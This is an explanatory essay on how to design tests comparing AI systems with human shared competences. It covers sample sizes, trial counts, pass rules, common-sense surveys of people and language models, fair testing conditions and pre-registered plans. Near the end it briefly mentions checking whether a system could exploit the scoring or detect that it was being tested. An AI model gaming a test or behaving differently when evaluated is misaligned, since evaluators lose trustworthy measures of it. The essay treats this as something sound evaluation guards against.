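Before testing an AI system on a fixed set of human abilities, researchers have to decide which abilities people share, how many to test, how many times to test each one and how many mistakes to allow. They can settle much of this with short calculations, and some of the resulting numbers are larger than one might expect.

### Finding out what people share

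Researchers can collect candidate abilities from infant and animal experiments, adaptive behaviour scales and studies of patients with brain damage. They also need to set a threshold for keeping an ability on the list, such as at least 95 per cent of adults having it. To check this, they have to test a sample that represents the whole adult population, including the people most likely to fail, such as those who left school early or seldom use a computer.

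If exactly 95 per cent of adults had an ability, the chance that 59 randomly chosen adults would all show it is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. So if all 59 show it, researchers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that more than 95 per cent of adults have the ability. In practice somebody usually fails, so the sample has to be larger. If 10 people out of 500 fail, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3.4 per cent of the population would fail.

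Each person should also answer several questions. Suppose 5 per cent of all answers are wrong. One adult in 20 may lack the ability, or everyone may have it and slip one time in 20. With ten questions each, 95 per cent of people would get full marks in the first case and about 60 per cent (0.95^10) in the second.

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) give a reason not to skip all this and rely on what seems obvious. They gathered 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as self-evident, or at least plausible enough to persuade others. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 randomly chosen claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

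Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides for a reading group, sets out how the researchers scored a claim:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict what the majority thinks

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. That gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a score of 0.83 for the claim. A claim that splits people evenly has a consensus of zero, so it scores zero however well they predict one another's answers.

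Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who gave the same answers to the same claims, and found much less agreement than the phrase "common sense" suggests. In a selection of 50 claims, the largest group that agreed on a quarter of them contained about 8 per cent of people, and hardly anyone agreed on half. Nobody rated every claim, so the researchers filled in the missing answers with a statistical model that they thought probably overstated the agreement. According to Penn Today, age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely someone's answers matched other people's, and the researchers saw comparing cultures as a logical next step.

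These results do not show that adults share few abilities. About 31 per cent of the claims were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails, and rejecting an aphorism doesn't show that someone lacks an ability. *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, an article from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab, notes that plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Even for those, the study can't show that a claim meets a threshold of 95 per cent, because only about 23 people rated each one. If all 23 agreed, the true share could still be as low as 88 per cent. The study does show that one person's sense of the obvious can be a poor guide to what others accept. A test of shared competence should have people do things, such as find a hidden object, and count how many succeed.

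### The same survey with language models

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions about each of the 4,407 claims. A model scored well if it agreed with the human majority and correctly predicted what the majority thought. To compare a model with a particular person, the researchers used only the 50 claims that person had rated.

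The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of its time, outscored only about a third of people, while the much smaller Flan-T5-XXL did about as well as one version of GPT-4. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

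Nguyen and colleagues also compared which claims people and models found most commonsensical. The best models' scores for the claims correlated with people's at 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the people correlated at only 0.60, probably in part because each half had only about a dozen ratings per claim.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that researchers should locate a model within the spread of human scores rather than set a fixed pass mark, because questions like theirs seldom have a correct answer. That is reasonable for opinions and proverbs, but a question about where a hidden coin is has a correct answer, which nearly everyone gives. For such questions, we learn little from a model's position among people and more from its share of correct answers. Almost all the models they tested also scored higher when they counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world,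 so part of the models' low standing came from the kind of claim the models had to judge.

### How many times to test each ability

Suppose researchers want to show that a system fails at some task less than 1 per cent of the time. If its true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − f)^n

If a system fails 1 per cent of the time, its chance of completing every trial without a failure first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. A system that completes 299 trials without a failure has therefore shown, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 1 per cent. Researchers need 473 trials if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two.

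A good system can easily fail this test by chance. One that fails once in 200 attempts meets the requirement, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. After a failed test, researchers can conclude only that they have not yet shown the system to be reliable enough, not that it is unreliable.

The trials also have to differ from one another. A system that correctly answers one question about a coin in a box will probably answer 298 near-copies correctly, so the researchers will learn little from the copies. They need to vary the objects, the setting, the wording and the way the object disappears.

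At 30 seconds a trial, 299 trials on each of 100 abilities would take about 249 hours. A machine can do that, but no volunteer would, and a person's answers would soon reflect boredom rather than ability. Researchers can spread the trials over many people, which gives an average failure rate for the group but doesn't show how often any one person fails.

### How many abilities to test

If a system lacks 2 per cent of the abilities that people share, a test of one randomly chosen ability will probably miss the gap. The chance that n random choices include at least one missing ability is

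1 − 0.98^n

This reaches 95 per cent at 149 abilities. The lists in earlier sections are far shorter. CoreCognition covers 12 abilities, Hernández-Orallo names 14, and Google DeepMind's framework has 10 faculties.

Testing 149 abilities 299 times each would take 44,551 trials, but finding gaps takes fewer. A system that lacks an ability altogether should fail often. If it fails half the time, five trials have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the gap. Testing all 149 abilities five times each would take 745 trials and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Researchers could then keep the longer series of trials for abilities where rare failures would do serious harm.

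The calculation assumes that researchers can draw abilities at random from a complete list, but no such list exists. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), a proposal for a research field, lists the definition of common sense and suitable tests for it as open questions. Shared abilities are also hard to notice. People tend to become aware of one when they find that an infant, a patient or a machine lacks it.

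Another difficulty is that abilities don't come in natural units, so a percentage of abilities is meaningful only for a particular list. Suppose a system has trouble only with hidden objects. On a list of 50 abilities, with one entry for hidden objects, it lacks 2 per cent. If somebody splits that entry into ten, such as objects under cups, behind walls and in the dark, the list has 59 entries and the same system lacks 17 per cent.

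Researchers can estimate how many abilities a list leaves out. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. In the same way, two teams could list abilities separately. If one team names 80, the other names 60 and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. Together the teams have named 100, so about 20 are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same abilities, which is likely when all their members are healthy adults. Researchers could also choose moments at random from ordinary people's days and record the abilities each one required. This can reveal abilities that nobody thought to list, though it would rarely capture what people do in emergencies.

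### How many mistakes to allow

Conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in every ability, suits shared competences, but applied strictly it would fail most people. If someone is tested once on each of 100 abilities and has an independent 99 per cent chance of passing each test, their chance of passing them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

Allowing a few mistakes overall doesn't solve the problem. About 98 per cent of such people would make three mistakes or fewer, but a system that is perfect at 99 abilities and completely lacks the hundredth would make only one, so it would pass too. To tell an occasional mistake from a missing ability, researchers have to test each ability repeatedly and set a separate allowance of mistakes for it. The table compares three rules for a test of 100 abilities. The last column is for an ability at which a system succeeds only half the time.

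| Rule for each ability | Chance that a person who is 99% reliable passes all 100 | Chance that the rule detects the weak ability |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, no mistakes | 37% | 50% |
| Five trials, at most one mistake | 91% | 81% |
| Ten trials, at most two mistakes | 99% | 95% |

The ten-trial version is much fairer to people and much better at finding the weakness. Its 1,000 trials take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each, which a paid volunteer could spread over several days.

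But the 99 per cent figure and independence are both assumptions. A tired person makes several mistakes in a row, and people recognise faces more reliably than they follow a spoken instruction with three steps. The allowance therefore has to come from a human reference sample. Researchers would give the whole test to a few hundred adults and set the limits so that, for instance, 95 per cent of them pass. Each person has to be tested on every ability, because a figure that combines many people's results, like ARC Prize's 100 per cent, can't show how many abilities one ordinary person would fail.

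*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI researchers have been careful about judging machines but much less careful about choosing and scoring the people used for comparison. Setting a pass mark of 100 per cent without trying it on people is one example. The opposite mistake is to allow more errors on a test that many people fail until they pass, which makes it too easy for everyone, including the machine. Researchers should instead take the ability off the list, because an ability that many people lack is not a shared competence.

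### Using many abilities in one task

A system that passes a separate test of each ability may still be unable to use them together. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The system then completes the task 0.99^50 of the time, or 61 per cent. The next table extends this calculation, and its last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show each level of reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

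| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 59 |
| 99% | 61% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

A researcher who wants to predict success on long tasks from single steps alone therefore needs thousands of trials per step. Testing some long tasks directly is easier.

People usually succeed at many 50-step tasks, such as cooking a meal, partly because they notice and correct their mistakes. If a cook gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, her effective reliability per step is 99.9 per cent, and she finishes the meal properly 95 per cent of the time. An equally skilled cook who corrects none of her mistakes would do so 61 per cent of the time. The Center for AI Safety found that longer freelance projects did not fail more often, which is another reason not to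 treat every task as a chain of equal steps.

Failure at a long task can also make a system look less able than it is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise of ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. The exercise is harder than a single addition but requires no more understanding of numbers. They call combining tasks this way amalgamation and say that test developers often use it to make questions harder.

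Researchers can compare a system's success rate on a long task with the rate predicted from its results on the separate steps. If the prediction is 61 per cent and the system succeeds 20 per cent of the time, it probably has trouble with something the separate tests left out, such as remembering which steps it has already done. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it is probably correcting its mistakes. People should attempt the same long tasks, because they may fall short of the prediction too.

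### Fair conditions for people and machines

A system may also fail because the test prevents it from showing an ability it has. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

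Psychologists who study infants rely on this distinction. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their favourite toys for some reason other than ignorance, perhaps poor control of their hands. The same reasoning can confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

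Firestone draws three guidelines from studies of image recognition. One is to give the machine human limitations. Programs that classify pictures can mistake one object for another after changes too small for people to see, and some researchers took this as a sign that machines process images differently from people. In one experiment, researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina before the programs classified them. To make the programs call a cat a dog, the researchers then had to change the picture so much that people who saw it briefly called it a dog too.

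Another guideline is to test people under the machine's limitations. Some programs label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". A person would never describe it that way, but the program has to choose from a fixed set of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels in that set, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed these data using a different statistical approach, and its reviewers noted that the agreement was still above chance.

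The last guideline is to adapt the task to whoever or whatever is being tested. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a certain size. A program's accuracy on the same pieces fell gradually. This looked like a basic difference between people and the program, but other researchers pointed out that the pieces had been selected by testing people. When pieces were selected by testing the program instead, its accuracy dropped sharply too.

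Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but were close to guessing when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers ruled out low visual acuity as the cause. These networks are old, so the example is useful mainly because it shows how to establish that a failure is real.

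Firestone's advice carries risks, because a determined defender can blame every failure on the conditions, and an experimenter who keeps adding help may end up doing the task for the system. Researchers can limit these risks by deciding beforehand what help to allow, giving people equivalent help, and publishing the results with and without it. That decision should cover the harness, which can change a score as much as the model does. For an employer, the conditions of the job matter most, because a system that can follow a spoken instruction in a quiet laboratory is no use if it can't follow one in the kitchen where it has to work.

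Readers can judge whether a comparison between people and an AI system was fair only if the researchers report how they tested the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. Developers must also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between their test and the AI system's. If there was no human comparison, developers must explain why. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) write in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that rigorous comparisons of people and algorithms on the same task help to support accurate claims about how often an algorithm succeeds. For shared competences, participants' qualifications matter less than whether the sample includes adults of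 all kinds.

### Rating the task instead of comparing with people

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach that needs no human reference sample. They describe what each question demands and then find out which demands a system can meet. They wrote 18 scales covering abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and spatial reasoning, as well as several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and every level has a description and three sample questions.

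One example is a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The question might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. Then 15 language models answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers selected questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the one being measured, and plotted each model's success rate at each level. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

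Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the selected questions correctly. If a developer added many copies of the hardest questions to the test, that percentage would drop below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change the ability either.

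The researchers used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. To test the predictions, they paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and calculated how often the predictions favoured the one it got right. Guessing would give 0.5. The table compares this method with a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

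| Questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the predictor had already seen | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower than before |

The ratings predicted about as well as the trained model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, which matter more to someone deciding whether to use a system for a new job. At 0.75, many predictions are still wrong. *Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of the scales to select smaller sets of questions, making models cheaper to test.

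The approach suits a test of shared competence because easy questions can stay in the test. A question at level 1 is useful even if every person passes it. The ratings also show which abilities existing tests leave out. Most of the 20 benchmarks did not require understanding minds or reasoning about space, and only about 300 questions were suitable for measuring the understanding of minds. Researchers who want to improve coverage could start with these two abilities.

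However, like any list, the scales include only demands that somebody thought of, and this first version deals only with text. An ability of 4.3 also means success only half the time at that level, far below the 99 per cent reliability that people show at easy tasks. If the success rate falls along a standard logistic curve with a slope of 2 per level, a model with that ability reaches 99 per cent only at about level 2. A smooth curve would also describe a system badly if it failed some easy questions while passing harder ones.

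Researchers would need more than a prediction that a system will succeed at a task to support a claim that it matches people. They would have to give adults the questions and find the level on each scale that 95 per cent of them can reach. These levels could serve as pass marks, and would still apply if later researchers added harder questions.

### Does a new test move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI systems can object that critics set a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. Chess, the Winograd schemas and the bar exam each seemed important until a program did well at them, and a test of shared competence might look like the next requirement.

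A test of shared competence doesn't add a new requirement when someone has said that a system can do almost everything a person can do. That claim already includes keeping track of hidden objects and noticing when a file is empty, and the test checks part of it. Demanding these abilities from a system whose developers claimed only that it passes exams would be moving the goalposts.

A test of shared competence is misleading when critics choose the questions after seeing a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and a critic publishes a test made up of the other 20. The model scores zero on a test that people find easy, although it fails only 2 per cent of such questions. The 20 failures may be real and worth studying, but the score of zero results from how the critic chose the questions. Benchmarks built only from questions that current models get wrong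 have the same problem.

Critics and developers could avoid much of their disagreement by agreeing on the abilities, the number of trials, the harness and the pass rule before anyone runs the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes a similar step, in which evaluators would report their plan before using a test, try the test out, and calibrate the results they intend to compare with. They would also check whether a system had been exposed to the questions, could exploit the scoring or could detect that it was being tested.

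A fixed plan would also restrain developers. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. If its developers try 20 versions that are no better and publish only the best result, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass them all. A plan that limits them to one version, or makes them report all 20, removes this advantage.

The list of abilities can be incomplete even if the plan is fixed in advance. A system can pass without an ability that nobody thought to include, and researchers may notice the omission only when the system fails at work. They should then be free to add the ability to a later edition, provided they also test people on it and still count the earlier result as a pass of the earlier edition. Publishing the list early also can't settle what belongs to general intelligence, because people who think movement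 is essential will reject any list without it.

Once the abilities are published, developers can also train systems on them. This is useful if a system learns the ability in general, but it may learn mainly the format, as with the ARC puzzles. The plan should therefore name the abilities and the rules but keep the questions secret, and an outside group should write new questions in an unfamiliar format for each test. People would have to answer the new questions too, because a new format can make an easy task hard.
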